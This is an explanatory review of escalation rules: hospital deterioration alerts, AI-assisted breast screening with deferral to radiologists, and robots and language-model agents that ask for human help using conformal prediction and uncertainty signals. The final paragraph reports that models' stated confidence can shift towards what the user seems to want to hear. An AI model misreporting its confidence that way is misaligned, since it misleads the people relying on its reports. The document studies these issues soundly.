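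Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, watched staff on 12 English wards for 55 hours. One nurse didn't know that her patient had a high score. Others said a reading was usual for the patient. Staff often didn't call again if a patient's level of abnormality stayed the same, so a patient who failed to improve could be overlooked. When one nurse realised the observers were interested in scores, she tapped a doctor on the shoulder to report a few abnormal readings.

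Staff who trust their own judgement are sometimes right. NEWS-2 gives two points for extra oxygen, however much the patient needs, but the Nottingham nurses paid attention to whether the amount was rising. Among patients on the highest flows, 16% of observations led to a review when the need for oxygen had just gone up, compared with 4.7% when it was stable. Reviews of patients who scored exactly five changed the treatment 38% of the time, less often than reviews at lower or higher scores. Gonem and colleagues suggest that staff often called at five because the protocol required it, whereas below five they called because they were worried.

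Encouraging staff to follow the policy may not be enough. The Victorian charts came from a randomised trial called PRONTO. Trained facilitators worked on 18 of the 36 wards for six months, helping nurses overcome obstacles to measuring and escalating. The other 18 wards received the policy documents as usual, through staff meetings and email. Six and twelve months later, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often staff escalated care.

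People are also reluctant to call where nobody has rank or a history of bad calls. San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, had 20 volunteers build a 32-piece puzzle with a robot arm that fetched parts. The researchers had hidden the 23rd piece in a cardboard box. Participants only had to say "need help" to reach a human assistant outside the room, who could not see them. After realising they needed help, they took 2.1 minutes on average to ask, in a task that lasted about 26 minutes. Four took more than three minutes, and two never asked.

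In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants mentioned a fear of bothering people and seven a fear of being judged. Seventeen said they would have no such difficulty asking a robot, although none had tried it. The researchers inferred the moment of realisation from video, and participants may have spent some of the two minutes on sensible attempts to solve the problem. A two-minute delay matters a good deal more when a patient isn't getting enough oxygen than it does with a puzzle.

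### Alerts that bypass the bedside

*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues that these failures all occur in systems that rely on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. Industries that need high reliability build in a second route, so that the failure of one part doesn't bring down the whole system. On a ward, the second route is software that alerts a response team or a remote nurse directly.

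Such software sends an alert when it predicts that a patient is at high risk, not when it is uncertain. If the model is poor at recognising a patient's illness, it may produce a low score and no alert. Trials of these systems therefore test what happens when bedside staff no longer decide whether to call, but not how well a model's uncertainty would work as a reason for calling.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes Advance Alert Monitor, a system that Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation, introduced at 19 of its hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2019. Every hour, the software estimates the chance that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. If the estimate reaches 8%, the software alerts a specially trained nurse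 working remotely. Ward staff don't see the alert, because the designers wanted to spare them alert fatigue. The remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and contacts the doctor. The remote nurse then checks that the staff have followed the programme's steps.

The hospitals switched the system on one after another. In 15,487 hospital stays, a patient reached the alert threshold while the system was running. In another 28,462, a patient would have set off an alert, but the hospital did not have the system yet. Kaiser Permanente (2020) reports that 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died within 30 days. After adjusting for differences between the patients and for trends over time, Escobar and colleagues estimated a 16% reduction in the risk of death (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Before adjustment,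 17.7% of the first group and 20.9% of the second went to intensive care.

This is good evidence that the programme helped, but it is less clear how much the software contributed. The researchers randomised the order of only the first three hospitals, and the comparison group included patients from the year before any of the 19 hospitals had the system. Active hospitals also had rapid response nurses on duty day and night with no patients of their own. A hospital that bought the model and sent its alerts to nurses already looking after eight patients might see much less benefit.

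A July 2026 study tested alerts that went directly to the response team rather than through a remote nurse (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). It used the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into a widely used hospital record system, at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and notifies the team when a patient enters the highest-risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. After adjustment for risk, the odds of dying in hospital fell by 18%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

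Response team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, as one would expect if bedside staff had been making too few calls. But more than six in ten high-risk stays still had no activation, so the automatic message evidently did not always lead to a full team response. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the patient record, and the researchers credit the combination.

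An earlier British study on two ward areas found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested a monitoring system that relayed abnormal vital signs to the response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Like the New Jersey study, this one compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care could account for some of the difference.

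Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, addressed that problem by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should closely resemble each other apart from the alert, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the alert and the response to it, a method known as a regression discontinuity design. They studied 9,938 patients at one American academic hospital that used the same Epic score. An alert started a joint routine for the nurse and the physician. The share of patients who had a response team call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest fell by 10.4 percentage points.

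That measure counts a team call as a bad outcome, while in New Jersey more calls were part of the remedy. Fewer calls can be a good sign, because if a nurse and a doctor discuss a patient early enough, the patient may never need the emergency team. But a combined measure could also fall because staff called the team less often for patients who still needed it. The estimate applies mainly to patients near the threshold, and the sickest patients are well above it.

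Mount Sinai Hospital in New York compared units that received alerts from a machine-learning model with units where the hospital suppressed the alerts. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that patients in the alerted units were more likely to receive drugs to support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days.

The CONCERN trial has the strongest design of all because it assigned hospital units to the system at random. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses watch a patient more closely when something seems wrong, often before the vital signs change much. The trial's software turns the frequency and timing of their checks into an hourly risk score. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions.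 In-hospital deaths were 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in those without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. These rates are far below Kaiser's because the trial counted all patients, not only those who set off an alert.

However, CONCERN, the system with the best evidence of lives saved, makes nurses' concern visible and leaves the decision to call to the staff on the ward. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that the system displays its score to the whole care team, particularly nurses and physicians, because doctors and other staff rarely look at the comments in which nurses record their worries.

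This may work partly because a score gives a nurse more than a personal opinion to put to a doctor. For *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024) observed staff in two English hospital groups. The staff often said that junior colleagues found it easier to escalate a patient with a raised score.

### Alert volumes and the patients a score misses

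Software that called the response team for every high NEWS-2 score would make a lot of calls. Gonem and colleagues cite a rate of more than 35 alerts per 100 patient-days in a typical acute hospital, which is more than 175 alerts a day in a hospital with 500 patients. In the Nottingham unit, reviewing every score of five or more separately would have required about 13 times as many reviews as doctors carried out. Of the reviews they did carry out, 42% led to no change in treatment.

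Kaiser's threshold produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about 14 a day in the same 500-patient hospital. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Kaiser's counts only new alerts, but the difference is still large. However, at Kaiser's 8% threshold, the model identified only 49% of the patients who went on to deteriorate. It also produced many false alarms, since a patient exactly at the threshold has a 92% chance of not deteriorating in the next 12 hours. The model's AUROC was 0.82, so a lower threshold would catch more patients only by sending more alerts about patients who would not deteriorate.

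NEWS-2 also misses patients, despite its many alerts. About 15% of the urgent reviews in Nottingham, 101 of 687, were for patients who scored below five. These are only the patients somebody noticed, so the study can't show how many others were missed. Of 151 escalations that Ede and colleagues observed, 77 began with something other than the score, such as bleeding, infection or chest pain. On one ward in the 2019 study, the two patients whom staff considered the sickest were bleeding from the gullet, and neither scored high enough to trigger a call.

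Bedside staff therefore need to keep the authority to call for help, even where software can call for them. Requiring them to report every raised score takes up their time and adds little. In the 2024 observations, staff made the second most common kind of escalation largely to pass on a score, often when they had little concern about the patient.

Some hospitals limit the number of alerts doctors receive by having someone else review them first, as Kaiser does with remote nurses and Nottingham does with experienced coordinators. Others build the limit into the software. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, built a system that recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff when it passes a threshold. After each page, the system sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. If the patient gets worse in that time, somebody at the bedside has to notice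 and call.

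## Breast screening software that calls for another look

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every breast screening mammogram, even if the first is sure of the result and hasn't asked for help. In Germany they work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, both discuss the images with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through this process. About 12% of their examinations went to a consensus conference, the programme recalled 4% of the women, and 0.6% had breast cancer.

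The second reading catches many cancers that the first misses. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, found that a single German radiologist flagged about 87% of the cancers that two found together. But radiologists read about 160 women's mammograms twice for every cancer they find, and many programmes are short of radiologists. Software that scores each mammogram for signs of cancer might let them use those readings more selectively.

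### Leaving the uncertain images to radiologists

Leibig's team proposed a rule called decision referral. The software gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and the designers set two thresholds. The software itself classifies examinations below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious. Everything in between goes to a radiologist, who doesn't see the score. Uncertainty triggers the referral, because a middling score means the software has trouble telling cancer from healthy tissue in that image.

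The researchers used one set of examinations to choose the thresholds. In the main setting, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of healthy women scored below the upper one. They then simulated the rule on 82,851 past examinations from two sites that had supplied no images for training the software.

| Arrangement | Cancers flagged | Healthy women cleared | Examinations the software correctly settled as normal |
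|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set to save the most readings | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software alone did worse than a radiologist, but the two together did better than the radiologist alone on both measures. The software made most of its mistakes on examinations with middling scores, which the rule refers to a radiologist. Its AUROC was 0.951 across all examinations and 0.982 across those it decided without referral.

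Leibig and colleagues assumed that the software's verdict would stand whenever it was confident, so the simulation doesn't show how radiologists would react to it. The simulation also included only cancers that screening had found, so it can't show how the software would have scored the cancers that both readers missed, which are the most important ones for a screening programme to catch. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the work.

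### Learning where the clinician does better

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, applies the learning-to-defer rule instead of decision referral, and works with diagnostic software that a hospital cannot retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe how it works:

1. For each of a set of past cases, the hospital supplies the software's score, the clinician's verdict and the truth, usually from a biopsy. CoDoC doesn't need the images.
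2. CoDoC estimates how often the clinician was right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. Few patients share exactly the same score, so it smooths the estimates using cases with similar scores.
3. The hospital chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for finding disease. The remainder is the weight for avoiding false alarms.
4. CoDoC works out the range of scores at which the clinician would do better than the software, given those weights.
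5. If a new patient's score falls in that range, a clinician reads the case in the usual way. Otherwise the software's verdict stands.

The fourth step is to calculate whether the clinician or the software should decide cases near a given score. Suppose 2% of all cancers and 1% of all healthy women score close to 0.6, where the software's verdict is "cancer". In the past, clinicians recognised 70% of those cancers and cleared 90% of those healthy women. Handing these cases to a clinician would lose 0.6 percentage points of sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and gain 0.9 points of specificity (the share of healthy women cleared). With equal weights, the clinician should decide. If sensitivity has a weight of 0.7 and specificity 0.3, the weighted loss is 0.42 and the weighted gain is 0.27, so the software should decide.

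The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, using it to select either the software's result or the usual double reading. It found about as many cancers as double reading, while recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, put the reduction in false positives at 25%, but the specificities in the paper, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction of about a fifth.

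CoDoC and Leibig's simpler search for two thresholds gave nearly identical results when there were many past cases. CoDoC did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from. When data are that scarce, many pairs of thresholds fit the past cases equally well, but some of them fail on new patients. CoDoC's smoothing makes it less likely to choose a pair that fails.

In tuberculosis screening, deferral sometimes didn't help. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays in Bangladesh. It reduced false positives for three of them but didn't improve the two most accurate. The researchers then checked whether any deferral rule could have improved those two. They allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted them to the test cases themselves, which normally isn't a valid way to test a rule. Even then, the result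 was barely better than the software alone. The two programs were so much better than the radiologists that there was hardly any range of scores in which a radiologist would have done better. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for reviewers.

These were also simulations that used clinicians' past verdicts, and a radiologist who receives only the hard cases may read them differently. Thresholds also sometimes have to change when the software moves into a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, which did not affect anyone's care. The data from those sites differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to be reset.

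### An alert after the radiologist has decided

Eisemann's study, known as PRAIM, tested Vara's software in working clinics at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists decided every case. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal in the radiologists' worklist, and radiologists still read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without further help. If she called them normal, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area, and she had to keep or change her verdict.

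The safety net is a risk trigger because it responds to a high score rather than an uncertain one. It activates only when that score conflicts with the radiologist's verdict, so it doesn't interrupt a radiologist who has already noticed the problem.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the 260,739 in the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 0.9% |
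| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 | 0.4% |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 0.2% |
| Woman had breast cancer | 204 | 0.08% |

Radiologists changed their verdict after 48% of the alerts, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all the women recalled in the AI group. Alerts came up in roughly one in 120 examinations and didn't take long to deal with. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither an alert nor a normal tag. If each of the 2,233 alerts added the 69-second difference, together they added about 43 hours of reading, or 13 minutes for each cancer, not counting the conferences and recalls that followed.

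Eisemann and colleagues' claim that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers is probably too strong. For more than half the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the Vara viewer, and the other could have sent some of these cases to the consensus conference anyway.

Radiologists in the study chose a viewer for each examination instead of being assigned one at random, and they could already see the normal tags when they chose. Some read the tagged examinations in the Vara viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. This meant the two groups weren't comparable, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. After adjusting for the pair of readers and the software's tag, they estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without,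 an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls did not rise. A check with a made-up intervention found almost no remaining bias, but its margin of error was more than ten percentage points either way.

The switching also weakened the safety net. In the comparison group, 3,140 examinations scored high enough for an alert, but no radiologist saw it because neither reader had used the Vara viewer. The software could alert a reader who had no doubts, but only if that reader was using the viewer, and readers tended to avoid it for the more difficult images.

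More than half of the estimated increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never become dangerous, so finding them may lead to needless treatment. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

### When the software is wrong

PRAIM radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. When the study appeared, nobody could yet tell how many of those women had cancer, so it was unclear whether the radiologists had correctly dismissed false alarms or missed cancers. The researchers planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

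The normal tags could lead to missed cancers if radiologists relax when they see one. Radiologists did spend less time on tagged images, a median of 16 seconds. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (13 per 100,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group (23 per 100,000). The lower rate in the AI group is consistent with radiologists trusting the tag too much. But both groups sent about 5% of tagged examinations to the consensus conference, so radiologists who used the Vara viewer were no less willing to disagree with the tag. Because there were so few cancers and no randomisation, the figures justify only further investigation.

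In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women after seeing boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas. The first reader, chosen at random, was either a radiologist or AI software. Overall, the second readers accepted about half of the first readers' false alarms and failed to correct 32 of their 52 misses. Their odds of correcting an error were about twice as high when the software had made it as when a radiologist had. They also made more corrections when they knew whether a radiologist or the software had drawn the boxes.

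Most of that scepticism concerned false alarms, so the study offers little reassurance about cancers the software misses. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags. The study had 95 cancers among 220 women, a far higher rate than in real screening, where a reader may go a whole day without seeing a cancer and has more reason to dismiss an alert.

A programme can take that choice away from the individual reader. At a German screening unit, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, sent every examination with the highest score from the program Transpara straight to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had called it normal. Among 15,356 women, double reading found 105 cancers and this extra step found ten more. The conference's caseload rose from 1,403 to 2,264, or 86 extra cases for each extra cancer. In PRAIM,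 the corresponding figure was about five changed verdicts per cancer. Much of the difference comes from the threshold, since Transpara flagged 8% of examinations and Vara's safety net only 1.5%.

All nine invasive cancers that only Transpara found were of a relatively slow-growing type. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that screening still needs human readers, even if the software finds more cancers than the average radiologist does.

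### One reader or two

The designs so far add or remove a reading based on past data or unrandomised comparisons. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomised 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, software that scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader. This trigger is also based on risk, since a score of 10 marks a suspicious image. An image that leaves the software unsure gets only one reader if it scores below 10.

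Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group's higher detection rate didn't come with more false alarms. Radiologists did 44% less reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

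Randomisation makes the two groups comparable in a way that PRAIM's were not, but the trial tested two uses of the software together, setting the number of readers and helping radiologists detect cancers in the images. No woman in the AI group had more initial human readings than she would have had under double reading, and most had fewer. The additional cancers therefore can't have come from sending more images to a second radiologist. They must have come from the software's help with detection, or perhaps from radiologists paying more attention because they had fewer readings to do. The routing rule's contribution was to reduce the radiologists' work, apparently without reducing the number of cancers found.

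Interval cancers are the best available check on that, because they include cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did.

The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of a total that also includes interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening, and about a third from the 0.2 fewer found afterwards. The next screening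 might have found some of the extra cancers, and others might never have caused harm.

There is evidence against the pessimistic reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, unlike in PRAIM. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), although the trial presents this comparison as descriptive only. Results from later screening rounds would do more to settle the question than another count of cancers found.

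Other prospective trials don make the estimate much more certain, because they tested different uses of the software. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD it replaced one of two radiologists, and in Korea's AI-STREAM it assisted radiologists who read mammograms alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines these trials with MASAI and estimates a 13% increase in detection, with a range from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more, but advises against using the figure.

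Using a single reader for 90% of women is safe only if few cancers receive the lower scores. In Norwegian records, 87% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 on the version of Transpara used in MASAI, but only 45% of the interval cancers did. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans for more than half of those interval cancers. A second radiologist might not have caught them either, as some may not have been visible yet. A newer version raised the share of screen-detected cancers scoring 10 to 93.5% but did not change the share of interval cancers.

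## Robots and software agents that ask when measured uncertainty is high

A robot that follows spoken instructions has many possible actions, and the instruction may not make clear which one the user wants. This differs from breast screening, where software chooses between two verdicts and patient records eventually show which was right. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule for when such a robot should stop and ask. Later work on robots and software agents has built on their system, KnowNo.

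In the main example, a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each option's letter becomes that option's score. Scoring whole sentences would work less well because longer sentences get lower probabilities, even when the actions they describe are equally sensible.

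### Setting the cut-off from past examples

The model's scores may be badly calibrated, so a designer can't tell the robot to ask whenever its top score is below 85% and expect it to succeed 85% of the time. KnowNo instead uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that looks at how low the right answer's score fell in past examples. The designer chooses a tolerated failure rate, ε, and the procedure is then as follows:

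1. Collect *N* example situations and have a person mark the right action in each.
2. For each example, subtract the model's score for the right action from 1. A large result means the model gave the right action a low score.
3. Sort the *N* results from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In a new situation, keep every action that scores at least 1 − *q*.
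5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining actions to a person, who picks one, or stops the robot if none is right.

Suppose ε is 15% and there are 99 examples. The position in step 3 is 100 × 0.85, or 85. If the 85th result is 0.80, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.20. Here are three situations with made-up scores, leaving out the fifth option:

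| Action | Vague instruction | Clear instruction | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in (right) | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Put the metal bowl in | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Put both bowls in | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Leave both bowls out | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| What the robot does | Asks which bowl | Heats the plastic bowl | Heats the metal bowl |

In the third situation, the robot damages the microwave without asking. A stricter designer might set ε at 5%, which moves the position to 95. If the 95th result is 0.90, the cut-off drops to 0.10, and the robot asks in the third situation as well as the first. It would also ask in many other situations where its first choice was right.

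The right action is guaranteed to be among those kept with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds because a new situation from the same source as the 99 examples is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has an 85% chance of landing in the first 85 places. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor. If the person always picks the right action when it is on the list, the robot's plan is also right at least 85% of the time.

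That probability is an average over possible batches of examples as well as new situations, so an unlucky batch could produce a cut-off that is too lenient. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter version, which is 99% certain to deliver the target rate from the batch actually collected. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, they had to calibrate for about 89%. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

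### What the robots achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots, using Google's PaLM 2 language model. One robot sorted toy food according to preferences only partly stated in the instructions, and the other worked in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds actions in order of score until their scores add up to a set total. They tuned this rule to produce the same share of correct plans as KnowNo.

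| Task and rule | Target | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, every run |
| Sorting food, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of runs |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of runs |
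| Kitchen, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its planning targets and asked for help less often than the simpler rule, but it still asked often. In the kitchen, the model's first choice was wrong on about 38% of runs, and asking raised the share of correct plans by 25 points. If the runs were comparable, between 29 and 42 of every 67 requests were false escalations. The researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot that usually receives clear instructions should need less help.

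The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were right. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, so it doesn't cover failures such as dropping a bowl. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly. The experiments were designed to make this true, but the doctors and nurses in earlier sections show how hard this is for people.

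### Where the guarantee stops

The promised success rate is an average over all situations. A robot could succeed on 94% of ordinary instructions and only 4% of those involving dangerous objects. If one instruction in ten involves a dangerous object, overall success is 85%, which would still meet an 85% guarantee. A user who mainly wants to avoid fires would need separate calibration on dangerous instructions, with enough examples of them.

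The guarantee also depends on new situations coming from the same source as the examples. If designers calibrate the robot in an office and then sell it to families who give vaguer instructions and own different bowls, the right action may score below the cut-off far more often than 15% of the time. The robot will then act alone on wrong choices or offer lists without the right action, and the designers won't find out unless they label new examples.

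Conformal prediction also doesn't limit how often the robot asks. Even if the model's scores are meaningless, the robot can reach its target by asking almost every time. Ren and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B. The share of right plans stayed at 87%, but the request rate rose from 67% to 86%. If the model's scores are true probabilities, conformal prediction keeps the lists as short as possible on average. That doesn't necessarily minimise the number of requests, a goal Ren and colleagues left to future work.

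*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the changing conditions and the number of requests. Its method aims to make as few requests as possible while limiting how often the software fails to ask when help would have improved the answer. The software scores how likely help is to improve each answer and asks when the score passes a threshold. It also asks about a small random share of the cases below the threshold, because otherwise it could not detect the errors it lets through.

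After each request, the software compares the agent's answer with the one produced with help. If help improved the answer, the threshold drops when the case was below it, so the agent asks more, and rises slightly when the case was above it. If help made no difference, the threshold doesn't change. These adjustments keep missed escalations near the chosen limit over many cases, even if new cases don't resemble old ones. In tests on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, the method used help much less often than letting Gemini 2.5 Flash choose when to ask, with a similar or lower rate of missed escalations.

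The random checks take up reviewers' time on cases that look safe, but they also give organisations a record they usually lack of how reviewers would have decided cases that nobody escalated. Two of KnowNo's weaknesses remain. The limit is still an average, so it doesn't protect any particular kind of case. And an agent whose score can't distinguish the cases that need help must still ask about roughly 90% of all cases to miss no more than 10% of those that need it. Where no one can check the right answer, Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting any change after help as an improvement, which is reasonable only if the helper is reliable.

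Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment. If a robot allows a 5% failure rate at each of ten steps, its failure rate over the whole task could reach 50%. KnowNo avoids this by giving each example task the lowest score that any of its correct actions received, and calibrating on those scores. The guarantee then covers the whole task, but the cut-off at every step is more cautious. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, but it still calibrates on each task's lowest score and draws its examples from the same source as the tasks the robot will face.

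### Five signals of a model's uncertainty

Since the guarantee holds for any score, its quality mainly affects how often the system has to ask. KnowNo takes its score from token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, average them so that length matters less, or measure token entropy, which is how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives at each position.

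These measures come from a single run and require almost no extra computation. However, many commercial services reveal the probabilities only after the answer is complete, or not at all. The measures also don't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about substance. For example, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", even though both give the same answer. A model can also give high probabilities to the tokens of a wrong answer, so low entropy doesn't mean the answer is right.

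Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers match, the confidence is 70%. This works with any model, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one answer. It also requires a way to tell whether two answers match. Lin and colleagues point out that this is harder for actions than for facts, because two differently worded database queries can return the same result, and the same command can have different effects once the environment has changed.

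Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. A second, smaller model checks each pair of answers and puts them in the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the groups, where *p* is the share of the samples in each group. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of samples puts it on a scale from 0, when all the samples agree, to 1, when no two do. Ten samples that split into groups of seven, two and one score about 0.35.

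In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested a simplified version of semantic entropy as a trigger for passing questions from a small model to a larger one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the signal separated the small model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.871. Routing by this signal was up to nine percentage points more accurate than routing the same number of questions at random.

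Semantic entropy had looked just as promising in an earlier test on made-up arithmetic problems, but a rule that only counted the digits and operations in each question did almost as well without running a model. The signal had picked out long sums. Token probabilities did worse on the same problems, with an AUROC below 0.5, so the model was on average more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. On GSM8K, semantic entropy beat the comparable measure of difficulty by a wide margin, so there it added information beyond question difficulty.

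Pishehvar and colleagues also distinguish finding errors from finding errors that escalation can fix. The small model is already right on the easiest questions, and the large model also fails on the hardest, so escalation helps mainly with those in between. In a test on facts about obscure subjects, neither model had the knowledge, so escalation was the wrong remedy however well the signal worked. This is the comparison between *p* and *h* from the first section, with a larger model as the reviewer.

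Taking ten samples per question can also cost more than it saves. Suppose a system takes *k* samples from the small model for every question, then sends a share *r* of the questions to the large model. This is cheaper than always using the large model only if a large-model answer costs more than *k*/(1 − *r*) times as much as a small-model sample. With ten samples and 30% of questions escalated, it must cost over 14 times as much, but the large model in the GSM8K test is only about 12 times the size of the small one. This matters less when the reviewer is a person, whose time usually costs far more than ten short answers from a small model.

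Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. The designer asks the model how likely it is to be right, which adds a line of output and works with any model. Lin and colleagues report that the numbers tend to be high and round, vary with the wording of the request, and can shift towards what the user seems to want to hear. The model generates the number by the same process as the answer, and the number need not reflect anything about how the model reached that answer.

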